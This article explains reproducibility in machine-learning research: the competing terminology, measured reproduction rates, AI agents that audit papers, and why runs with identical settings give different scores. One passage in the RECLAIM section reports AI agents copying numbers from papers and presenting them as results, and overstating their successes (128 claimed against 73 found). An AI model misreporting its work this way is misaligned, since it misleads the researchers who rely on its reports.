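# Reproducibility in machine learning research and shared databases of training runs and benchmark results

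## What it means to reproduce a machine-learning result

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a person. Most of its findings come from experiments in which researchers train a program, measure how well it performs a task, and report that their method beats an older one. Reproducibility is the extent to which such a finding can be obtained again. Researchers have often failed to reproduce earlier findings. Since at least 2007, some have argued for shared public databases in which scientists store the details and outcomes of their experiments so that others can check and reuse them.

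People may want to reproduce a number in a table, a working method or a general conclusion, and researchers use the same few words for all three. How much a shared database of training runs and benchmark results helps depends on which of these they want.

### The parts of an experiment

In an invented example, a team publishes a new method, B, for training programs to recognise what is in a photograph. The team reports that B labels 81.2% of the pictures in a public test correctly, against 80.6% for an older method, A. If the test has 10,000 pictures, B labels 60 more of them correctly than A.

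The team trains a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. The architecture is the form of the function. A training run is one execution of the training program, from initial weights, usually random, to a final model. At each step the program feeds the model a small batch of labelled pictures and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A common loss for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The program then changes each weight w to w − ηg, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and η, the learning rate, scales the change. A plot of the loss or accuracy over the run is a learning curve, and a copy of the weights saved during the run is a checkpoint.

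*Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (Raff, 2020) describes hyperparameters as the knobs that people must set because the algorithm does not learn them. Examples include the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training. A run's configuration is all of its settings, including the architecture, data, hyperparameters, software and hardware. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generators, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

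Researchers normally divide their pictures into three sets. The program adjusts the weights on the training data, the team compares hyperparameters and checkpoints on the validation data, and the test data is kept back for the final score. A benchmark is a public task with fixed data and a fixed way of scoring. The metric is the quantity scored, which here is the percentage of correct labels. Method A is the baseline, the older method that B is meant to improve on.

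### Four checks on one result

The team that invented B can begin by repeating its own run with the same code, configuration and seed. If it gets 81.2% again, it at least knows which settings produced its number. If it doesn't, the records may be incomplete, or somebody may have run parts of the analysis out of order, a common accident in the interactive notebooks that many researchers use. Small differences can also arise even when everything appears fixed, because arithmetic varies slightly between machines and software versions.

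In a rerun, other people use the authors' code and data to try to obtain the reported result. Success shows that the released files are complete and that they produce the reported number. It does not show that the code matches the paper. If the authors' script mistakenly feeds sharper test pictures to B than to A, anyone who reruns it will repeat the mistake and get the same 81.2% and 80.6%. A rerun may fail because a file is missing, a software library has changed or the number never came from this code, but the people involved can examine the program to look for the cause.

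In a reimplementation, other people write their own program from the paper's description. They would probably treat the pictures for A and B alike, so the sixty-picture gain would shrink or vanish. If the gain did appear, that would show that the description is sufficient and that the gain does not depend on a quirk in one piece of software. Raff prefers this check because a paper ought to contain what its authors learned, and because bugs in the original code can make a method look better than it is. A failure is harder to interpret, because the paper may leave out a hyperparameter, the new program may have its own bug, or B may be no better than A.

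A replication tests the claim under changed conditions, for instance on newly collected photographs. If B wins there too, that supports the general claim that B is better than A. If B loses, the original score can still be correct. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, point out that such a failure may mean the original conclusion was too broad, and that the method works only on, for example, smaller datasets or certain kinds of image.

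They also show that a successful rerun can hide a weak conclusion. When they trained eight architectures on a benchmark of handwritten digits, the ranking changed with the random seed. Fixing the seed would have made any one ranking repeatable, but it would also have hidden that another seed produced a different winner.

None of these checks requires identical numbers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, asks in *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, with no difference large enough to change the main claims. The condition about claims matters more than the tolerance. If a reimplementation gives 80.7% for B and 80.6% for A, both scores are within half a point of the published ones, but the reported improvement has almost disappeared.

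### Why the words do not match

ACM defines reproducibility, replicability and repeatability because it awards badges to papers whose results have passed a check. Under its current scheme, set out in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when a different team obtains it with the authors' artifacts, meaning their code, data and scripts. It is replicated when a different team obtains it with artifacts that team developed independently. A computation is repeatable when the original team can reliably repeat it.

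In May 2020, after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". According to *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018), the geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" in the early 1990s for running the same software on the same data, a task so mechanical that "a clerk can do it". Laboratory scientists already had a different convention. In analytical chemistry, repeatability concerns one person measuring several times in quick succession, and reproducibility concerns different staff in different laboratories. ACM based its original definitions on the vocabulary of measurement science, so it used "reproducibility" for the more independent check. Because of the swap, a paper badged "replicated" in 2019 and one badged "reproduced" in 2021 may have passed the same test. The change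 also left an inconsistency on the page for the old scheme, where the label "different experimental setup" now appears under "reproducibility", above text about using the author's own artifacts.

Other groups use different schemes. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, a report on the 2019 reproducibility programme of the NeurIPS conference, sort studies by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. Bouthillier and colleagues borrow three terms from medical researchers who wanted to avoid the dispute altogether. The table compares these schemes with the four checks.

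| Check | ACM since 2020 | ACM before the swap | Pineau and colleagues | Bouthillier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition by the same team | repeatability | repeatability | reproducible | methods reproducibility |
| Rerun | reproducibility | replicability | reproducible | methods reproducibility |
| Reimplementation, same data | replicability | reproducibility | robust | results reproducibility |
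| Replication on new data | replicability, if the team builds its own artifacts | reproducibility, on the same condition | replicable, or generalisable if the analysis is new too | inferential reproducibility |

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) concerns studies that rely on companies' language models. If the company has changed the model since publication, rerunning the original scripts is neither a reproduction nor a replication in ACM's sense. The terms also have more specialized meanings. Theorists, as in *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025), call an algorithm replicable if it gives the same output on fresh samples from the same population when the seed is shared. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) uses "reproducibility" to mean that a chatbot's answers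 stay consistent when somebody rewords the question.

In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 whose stated subject was repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. They sorted the papers by main concern into eight categories.

| Main concern | What the papers ask | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
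| Model selection | How to decide reliably which of several models is better | 19.8% |
| Reproducibility | Whether another team can get the result with the authors' code and data | 16.8% |
| Replicability | Whether another team can get it with different code or data | 15.8% |
| Meta and incentive | What encourages or discourages rigorous work | 13.9% |
| Repeatability | Whether the authors can get their own result again | 12.9% |
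| Maintainability | Whether a result survives as people, code and data change over time | 12.9% |
| Adaptability | Whether the original code gives similar results on new data | 4.0% |
| Label and data quality | Whether the labelling of data is consistent and accurate | 4.0% |

About 45% of the papers deal mainly with the three topics that ACM defines. The largest group is about how to tell whether B is better than A, a question of comparison and statistics that even a flawless rerun doesn't answer. The topics are not sharply separated. For example, Raff and colleagues define adaptability in one place as a test by the original authors and in another as a test by a different team.

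They also put the checks in order of difficulty. If a team cannot repeat its own experiment, there is no reason to expect that outsiders can rerun it, and if outsiders cannot rerun it, there is no special reason to expect a reimplementation to work. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Old code can stop running because a software library has changed, while the method still works for anyone who reimplements it.

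### Is a rerun worth the trouble?

Conferences and journals can ask for code more easily than for independent confirmation, so much of the field's effort has gone into making reruns possible. Chris Drummond, of the National Research Council of Canada, thinks this is a mistake. In *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (2009), he argues that scientists who accept a result are really accepting the idea it supports. The more a second experiment differs from the first, the more support it adds for the idea, because the differences rule out explanations that would fit only the original. A rerun is therefore the weakest form of reproduction, since it is kept as close to the original as possible.

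Drummond's example is the speed of light. In 1671 the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and he attributed this to the time light takes to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations that involved Jupiter's own motion. Most scientists accepted that light has a finite speed only after 1729, when James Bradley found evidence for it in the apparent movement of stars. Repeating Rømer's observations exactly would not have ruled out the rival explanations. In an online debate about his paper, Drummond applied this to the machine-learning claim that unlabelled examples can improve a classifier. He wrote that running the original experiment again adds nothing to the claim, whereas testing other algorithms on other datasets would.

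Drummond (2017), in *Reproducible research*, called rerunning a paper's code too weak a test even for a minimum standard. He now used "reproducibility" for what he had called "replicability" in 2009. He also argued that reviewers who must check that code regenerates a paper's tables will have less time to think about the paper's content, that most of the submitted code will go unused, and that the checking will feel like policing.

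In *Reproducible Research* (2012), a blog post on an earlier draft, the statistician Roger Peng agreed with most of the objections but drew the opposite conclusion. He accepted that exact reruns had never been essential to science, but argued that data analysis had become too complex for an article to describe fully, so people who doubt a finding need the materials to question it. He did not defend reruns as a guard against fraud, since a cheat can easily make a fraudulent result reproducible.

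Drummond and his critics agree on which checks provide the strongest evidence, but disagree about whether one can accept the original experiment as described. Drummond is concerned with support for an idea, and he assumes that the original result is worth supporting. In the invented example it is not, because the gain comes from a faulty script. An independent team that found no gain would have contradicted the paper without being able to explain why, and the two sides could go on blaming each other's programs. With the script, somebody can find the faulty line. Plesser makes this point against Drummond, arguing that preserved code and data give people a basis for tracing the error when a rerun fails. Pineau and colleagues concede that shared code can pass on mistakes and that reimplementation has its own value, but reply that checking a result with the code is much easier than producing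 it from scratch.

Drummond's forecast about the burden of checking code has held up less well. In 2019 NeurIPS encouraged authors to share code but did not require it. In a survey of its reviewers, 5,298 answers reported that a paper came with code, 2,255 that the reviewer had looked at it, and 1,315 that it had helped. Some reviewers were willing to look at code, then, though voluntary reading is less work than the compulsory checking that Drummond feared. AI agents can now do much of that work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), the better of two agents completed every task correctly for 78% of papers, and it recognised all ten cases in which the data or code were insufficient. Machine-learning papers are harder to reproduce. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers when the authors had released code, data and trained weights, and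 12% when they had released no code.

Cheap labour does not remove the limit that Drummond identified. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites evidence that automated checkers given an experiment's logs catch nearly all execution failures, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. The sharper pictures for method B would be such a mismatch.

In 2009 Drummond criticised several proposals, including one by Hendrik Blockeel and Joaquin Vanschoren for databases of machine-learning experiments, with an online log detailed enough for others to reproduce each experiment. He allowed that such databases might have other virtues, and in 2017 he acknowledged that Vanschoren's group saw reproducibility as only one of many benefits. The log of a single run is useful mainly for rerunning or inspecting that run. A database of comparisons between A and B comes closer to the varied evidence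 that Drummond wanted if its contributors used many seeds, architectures and datasets.

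## How often published results can be reproduced

Researchers measuring how often outsiders can reproduce published machine-learning results have reported rates from about 8% to 64%. They tested different papers, used different amounts of the authors' material, and set different limits on how far a new number could differ from the original. The highest rate comes from one researcher who never looked at the authors' code, and the lowest from a company that tested some of the most highly rated papers of 2026, most of which had public code.

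### Reimplementing 255 papers by hand

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, made the first measurement of how often published results can be reproduced. Between 2012 and 2017, he tried to reimplement 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017, each proposing at least one new method. He wrote all the code himself, apart from standard libraries. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For large speed-ups, the same order of magnitude was enough, so a program that ran 300 times faster could confirm a claim of 700 times. Where a paper ranked methods against each other, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

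By these rules, Raff reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. The last-resort rule is generous for benchmark results, where competing methods often differ by less than one percentage point. Raff also gave himself plenty of time, and left out papers from 2018 onwards because slow attempts might still have been unfinished. The sample reflected his own interests, and he excluded any paper if he had seen its code before reproducing it. This exclusion kept the test independent but may have raised the success rate, since people are most likely to look at the original code when they are stuck.

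In an earlier study, Gundersen and Kjensmo scored papers on features that ought to help others reproduce the results, such as a description of the method and available data. They put reproducibility at only 26%, but did not try to reproduce any results.

Raff tested whether such features help. He recorded 26 properties of each paper and found that ten were associated with successful reimplementation, including whether the paper gave its hyperparameters and how much computing power the work needed. The strongest association was with readability, measured by how many times he had to read a paper before his implementation was nearly complete. This finding is weaker than it looks, because a paper that needs many readings is almost by definition hard to reimplement. The year of publication made no detectable difference. Raff concluded that either there is no reproducibility crisis or it has lasted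 for decades, though he warned that most of his papers dated from 2000 or later. Papers with public code were no easier to reimplement, so authors who share their code do not seem to write clearer papers.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) note in *Position* that the reproduction rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. Authors who answer questions may also tend to have sounder results, so their help may not explain the whole difference. Still, the higher rate suggests that some of Raff's 93 failures came from details missing from the papers rather than from false results.

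### Volunteers and public code

In the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility programme, authors filled in a checklist about their experiments, and volunteers could enter a challenge to test the claims of accepted papers. The challenge covered 173 of 1,427 accepted papers, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues.

Similar challenges have run since 2018. The latest becomes an official part of NeurIPS on December 10, 2026, with 16 papers, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026). Volunteers choose what to test, and a committee then picks from reports that a journal has already accepted, according to NeurIPS's own *MLRC 2026*. Because of this selection, the reports are careful case studies but can't be used to calculate a success rate for the field.

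Most outsiders need the authors' code to reproduce a paper's results. Hicsonmez and colleagues checked whether papers accepted at five major conferences (CVPR, ICCV, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2021 to 2025 had public code for either training or testing the model. The share that did had risen for several years, but it fell at all five conferences in 2025, and at CVPR and ICLR the decline began in 2023. A shift towards theory cannot explain this, because the proportion of papers on experimental topics was growing. The share of papers with public model weights also fell, though less sharply.

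Hicsonmez and colleagues write that, in their experience, companies withhold code for legal reasons or to slow down competitors, while other authors say they lack the time to tidy it up. Authors have some incentive to share, since papers with code receive more than twice as many citations on average. But this is only a correlation, and well-known research groups may be more likely both to release code and to attract citations.

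Estimates of how often papers release code depend on where one looks for it. *RECLAIM*, the benchmark for AI agents mentioned in the previous section, used an agent to search the full text and supplements of NeurIPS 2025 papers. Of the 687 papers the agent could fully verify, about 77% had usable code. An earlier project, Paper2Code, found a link to a code repository in only 19.5% of papers from three 2024 conferences, but it searched only abstracts.

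Released code is often incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to compare 100 randomly sampled experimental papers with their code. They found code for 87 papers, but only 8 had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Results without code may still be correct, but nobody can rerun them. The agent listed 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between the paper's description and the code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% to be wrong and 10% to be either wrong or trivial.

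People who try to use released code often report problems on GitHub, the website where most researchers publish their code. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 such reports about 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. In more than half of the reports, the code had not crashed but the setup was wrong. Such errors are worse for a rerun than a crash, because a user can get a number without knowing it came from the wrong experiment. The collection does not give a failure rate, because it covers only the papers with reported problems, out of 12,686 accepted, and a paper without reports may work perfectly or have no users.

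Li and colleagues then hid the reports from four AI agents and asked each agent to predict the problems by reading the paper and the code, without running anything. Another model compared each agent's first ten predictions with the reports. The table gives the results for the ICLR 2026 papers.

| Model | Papers where the agent identified at least one reported problem exactly | Papers where it came at least close to one | Papers where it identified every reported problem exactly | Average cost per run |
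|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.7% | 89.7% | 34.8% | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% | 86.5% | 27.8% | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.6% | 89.0% | 25.6% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 33.0% | 82.1% | 18.3% | $0.22 |

GPT-5.5 was also the judge, which may have favoured it. The agents rarely raised false alarms about problems the authors had already fixed, with a rate of 3.5% for GPT-5.5 and lower rates for the others. For about a dollar a paper, an agent can usually point to the part of the code where a user will get stuck, though often not to the exact fault.

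### Agents that run the experiments

Two earlier benchmarks tested whether agents could carry out a full reproduction. In CORE-Bench (2024), agents rerun the released code of 90 papers and answer questions about the output. It includes only papers whose code was known to work, and recent models have nearly solved it. In PaperBench (2025), agents rebuild 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the original code, and a language model grades them against a detailed list of requirements that the papers' authors helped to write. Both benchmarks measure the agents' skill and give little evidence of how often published results can be reproduced, because CORE-Bench leaves out the papers that fail and PaperBench covers only 20.

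The *RECLAIM* team took 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers as the authors had left them. For each paper, they chose in advance one number to reproduce, from the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the main claim. For one paper, which presents a way to adapt models that connect pictures with text, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite photographs. The agent received the paper, links to whatever the authors had released, and up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. To succeed, it had to obtain the number, within a set tolerance, by running an experiment itself.

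Because agents can copy a number from the paper and present it as a result, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, traced each number through the logs. Three people also graded the runs without seeing its scores, and their verdicts on which papers the agents had reproduced matched the model's fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. The agents' own reports were less reliable. They reported 128 successes in 400 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and had 27.

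DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall. It reproduced 14 of the 34 papers with code, data and weights (41%), 9 of the 33 without weights (27%), and 4 of the 33 without code (12%). The previous section's 41% and 12% are these rates. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better on the papers without code, at 15%. The other two agents ran on MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.6-27B. Each agent tried each paper only once, and the gap between 41% and 27% could be chance, but the gap between 41% and 12% probably is not.

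The team used almost equal numbers of papers from each group, but papers with code but no weights were the most common at the conference. Weighting DeepSeek's three rates by the groups' actual shares gives an overall rate of about 30%. This estimate applies only to papers whose key experiment fits the budget and does not need a paid commercial model, since the team excluded the rest.

The team used four relatively cheap models and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so 41% is probably too low for the best agents of 2026. But the figure may also be inflated, because all four models are newer than the papers and their training data may include the released code.

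*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) compared stronger models on a different set of reproduction tasks. Hughes's team trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs other coding agents, specifically to reproduce papers. On held-out tasks, it outperformed the much more general Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A model's overall ability is therefore a poor guide to how many papers it can reproduce, and reproduction rates may rise quickly as developers train models for this work. Hughes graded attempts with an automatically generated rubric, so the scores are not comparable with *RECLAIM*'s pass-or-fail rates.

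### Two tests of ICML 2026

In the summer of 2026, two groups tested papers from ICML on a larger scale. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran the first effort as an open event with the website AlphaXiv. From July 15 to August 2, volunteers used their own coding agents to try to reproduce papers and published logbooks of the experiments, which an automated judge then checked. The first 750 applicants could get $20 each in computing credit, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026).

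Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, which contained 35,908 separate claims. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, which is a low bar because papers averaged about 16 claims each. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was refuted or in dispute, and 266 papers (12%) counted as fully reproduced. Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because files were missing or the test was too small.

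Some of the refutations exposed real errors. Participants found a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code minimised a different loss from the one in its theory. In another case, padding tokens, which are added to make texts the same length, had distorted the evaluation. Some authors confirmed the findings and began to correct their papers.

The second test came from SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. It examined all 168 papers that ICML chose for oral presentation, about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. Its system read each paper, downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper's claims. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these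 and more than 80% in only 8. The median paper scored between 28% and 30%, whether SAI counted every paper or only those with several testable claims.

SAI and Abid found similar reproduction rates, 8% and 12%, although SAI tested the papers that reviewers had liked best. Both counted a paper as reproduced only if nearly all of its claims held, while *RECLAIM* requires a single number from the adequate experiment that takes the fewest resources. Raff reproduced 64% of papers under a rule almost as strict as SAI's, but he could keep returning to a paper until he understood it.

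### Why a sound paper can fail the test

The rates above don't show what share of papers are wrong, because an attempt to reproduce a result can fail for other reasons. In *RECLAIM*, agents often gave up early, and failed attempts used on average 29% of their computing budget. On the papers with the largest budget, the four agents made 48 attempts, used 6% of the time available and succeeded once. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Some software also would not install on the type of processor in the team's computers.

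In another 76 runs, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. The team could not tell whether the agent had made a subtle mistake, the paper was wrong, or a different seed or machine had changed the result. Finding out would have meant reproducing the same papers by hand on the same computers, which the team judged too much work. Some failures did originate with the authors, because for seven papers the files released with the model gave a different setting from the paper.

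The cost of full reproduction leads people to run smaller tests. Huxiu (虎嗅网) put the median cost of fully reproducing one of SAI's papers at about $8,900, and 17 papers would cost more than $100,000 each. At *RECLAIM*'s price of $2 an hour for an H100, the $20 credit for ICML volunteers bought about ten hours.

In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a volunteer, JIghomena, tried to reproduce a paper about a new way to train and run language models on long texts. JIghomena gave ten mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, an existing small model unrelated to the paper's method, and it solved three. The results, labeled "toy-scale" in the logbook, are not evidence of whether the paper is right. Small tests can also make a false claim look true. In one ICML case, the counterexample appeared only after a longer run than the original experiments had used.

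Testers also make mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the ICML organisers withdrew one claimed refutation because the participant had compared running times in different units. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The organisers rechecked every claimed refutation, which is one reason to trust the confirmed errors more than the raw 23%.

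Dong and colleagues tried to separate failures that matter from those that don't by checking 36 papers before publication at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist that gave, for each table and figure, the command to run, the expected output and anything outsiders could not reproduce, such as results from private data. An agent running on GPT-5.5 then spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 results, recording whether the code produced output and whether that output matched the paper. A second agent decided separately whether the authors needed to do anything, and human reviewers approved each request before it was sent.

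The code produced no output for 85 of the results. In 68 of these cases the agent made no request to the authors, usually because the full experiment would have taken too long or the checklist had already explained the limitation. Three of the 48 results that did run needed attention because the output was incomplete or did not match. The reviewers sent ten author teams 20 requests, 14 of them about missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every request. For six of the requests, the agent had confirmed only that the missing code had been added, and nobody had reproduced the full result.

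The agent's judgement varied from one check to the next. Dong and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the first check three times on 39 results from those ten papers, and it flagged 22, 25 and 21 of the results. With blank checklists, it flagged 28, 29 and 27. The checklist gave the agents useful context but could also mislead them. The authors had given instructions to assemble one table from saved results, and all three agents with the checklist did so. An agent without those instructions traced the numbers back to the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

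MLSys 2026, a conference on the engineering side of machine learning, also used an agent to check submissions. Authors fixed or explained the problems it found, and the agent then checked their answers. For some papers, it read the authors' logs of the original training runs instead of repeating the training. This takes far less compute than a rerun but relies on the logs being genuine. Hicsonmez and colleagues want reviewers everywhere to check such logs.

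## Why the same training run gives different numbers

In *RECLAIM*, agents sometimes ran the right experiment but did not reproduce the published number, and the team could not tell whether a different seed or machine had caused the gap. Either one can change the score. Two runs with the same architecture, data and hyperparameters normally end with different weights and slightly different scores, and the differences are often as large as the improvements that papers report.

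Some of this variation comes from random choices that researchers build into training because randomness tends to produce better models. Fixing the random seed removes that part. The rest comes from how computers round and add numbers, and it can remain even after every seed is fixed.

### Random choices built into training

A run starts from random weights, because units that started with equal weights would all learn the same function. The program then feeds in the training examples in random order, usually reshuffling them for each epoch (one pass through the data). Many image programs also use augmentation, flipping or cropping each picture at random so that the model rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Some models use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the model to zero at each step to make it less likely to memorise the training data.

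Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared the effects of these choices by training a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. For each source of randomness, they trained the classifier 100 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The standard deviation of the final accuracy, which measures how far runs typically fall from their average, was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights changed, 0.25 for the order of the pictures and 0.23 for augmentation. If these effects were independent, the three together would give about 0.41, the square root of the sum of the squares, but varying every source at once gave only 0.26.

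Language models show a similar pattern. They learn to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their loss is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss for a model with 300 million parameters (weights) was 0.0076 nats when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs, which is too few to tell which source causes more variation.

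All these experiments kept the same training and test examples. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) also redrew the examples at random, 200 times for each of five tasks. This changed the scores more than anything else they varied. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the data order. Much of the effect of redrawing comes from the limited size of the test set. If method B from the invented example in the first section has an 81.2% chance of labelling any picture correctly, its score on 10,000 random pictures has a standard deviation of √(0.812 × 0.188 / 10,000), or 0.39 points. Part of this noise cancels when A and B are tested on the same pictures, but a new test set could still shrink a gain of 0.6 points.

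A standard deviation can also hide runs that fail outright. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, 16 times with identical settings but without fixing the random seeds. The best model reached 99.0% accuracy and the worst 8.6%, and four of the 16 scored below 20%. Large models can fail this way too. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four language-model runs that differed only in their seeds, all trained on text deliberately mixed with noise. In two of them the loss shot up and stayed high, while none of the 20 seeds tried on clean text failed. A team that tried the noisy data only once could have concluded that it was harmless or that it ruined training, depending on the seed.

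### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most of the numbers used in training in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and an exponent, and they round after almost every operation. As a result, the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ first gives a total of 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, while adding 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ first gives 0.1.

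- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside 10²⁰ and rounding discards it.
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first.

In training, the rounding error in a sum usually affects only the last digits, but every step involves a huge number of long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum among many parallel threads. In some operations, each thread adds its part to the same place in memory as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing and can change between runs on the same chip. Pham and colleagues list two more causes. Low-level libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN time several ways of doing the same calculation and use the fastest, which may differ between runs. Programs that load data in parallel may also deliver the examples in a different order, even with a fixed seed.

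A single order-dependent operation can make every training run unique. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), researchers left one such operation in an otherwise repeatable program and trained 1,000 models on the same data. No two models ended up with the same weights.

Pham and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training an image classifier, WRN-28-10, 16 times with every seed fixed, on the same type of GPU and with the same library versions. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, the widest gap they found with fixed seeds. The gap between the best and worst of 16 runs is usually about 3.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was probably near 0.8 points. An earlier paper had reported an improvement of that size on WRN-28-10. Accuracy on individual classes varied far more, ranging from 38.1% to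 90.5% for pictures of camels.

In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% of 901 researchers and practitioners did not know or were not sure that such variation existed. Only about 19.5% of 225 then-recent papers that trained and evaluated models used repeated runs to measure it.

### How a rounding error grows

A change in the last digit of one number can alter a model's accuracy because training can amplify small differences. Suppose two copies of a run differ by a tiny amount d in one weight. At the next step, each copy subtracts the learning rate η times the slope of the loss at its own weight. The two slopes differ by about hd, where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes with the weight. The difference between the copies becomes about (1 − ηh)d. It shrinks if ηh is between 0 and 2, and grows if h is negative or ηh is greater than 2.

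The usual loss has no negative curvature when a model has a single layer. When Summers and Dinneen slightly changed the initial weights of such models, training stayed close to the original run throughout. With several layers, the loss has negative curvature in some directions, so small differences can compound from step to step.

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer classifier with all randomness switched off, then changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and trained it again. The gap between the two models' accuracies grew from 0.18 points after one epoch to 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. After all 500 epochs, the original model scored 90.0% and the altered one 90.12%.

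Repeating the experiment with other weights produced roughly as much variation as changing all the initial weights. Anything that alters even one weight triggers the same instability, so different sources of randomness have similar effects, and combining them does not add their effects together. Models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. Pairs trained from different initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test pictures.

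### Other chips, versions and frameworks

Many frameworks, the software libraries used to write training programs, have a deterministic mode that makes a run repeat exactly on one machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains why the result may still differ on another machine. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different types of processor.

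The number of chips matters too, because each chip adds up its share of a sum before the program combines the shares. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on two GPUs and again on four. Repeating the two-GPU run gave results identical to the last bit, but the four-GPU run had a different loss. Switching from two GPUs to four also changed some of the model's predictions before any training. It changed 18 times as many with a 4-bit number format as with a common 16-bit one, so this source of variation may grow as companies adopt low-precision formats to save money.

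The *rig training logs*, which a developer published in August 2026, show the effect on the final loss. They cover 342 training runs of small language models on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The developer checked that the program supplied identical batches of text however many processes shared the work, but the final losses on 8 and 16 chips still differed by 0.004 to 0.023 nats for the same configuration and seed. Changing the seed makes about as much difference. The developer attributes the gap to the order of addition and to differences in the compiled program. The 8 chips were also of a newer type than the 16, so the gap could come from the type of chip as well as the number. Either way, identifying a run requires its hardware as well as its seed and hyperparameters.

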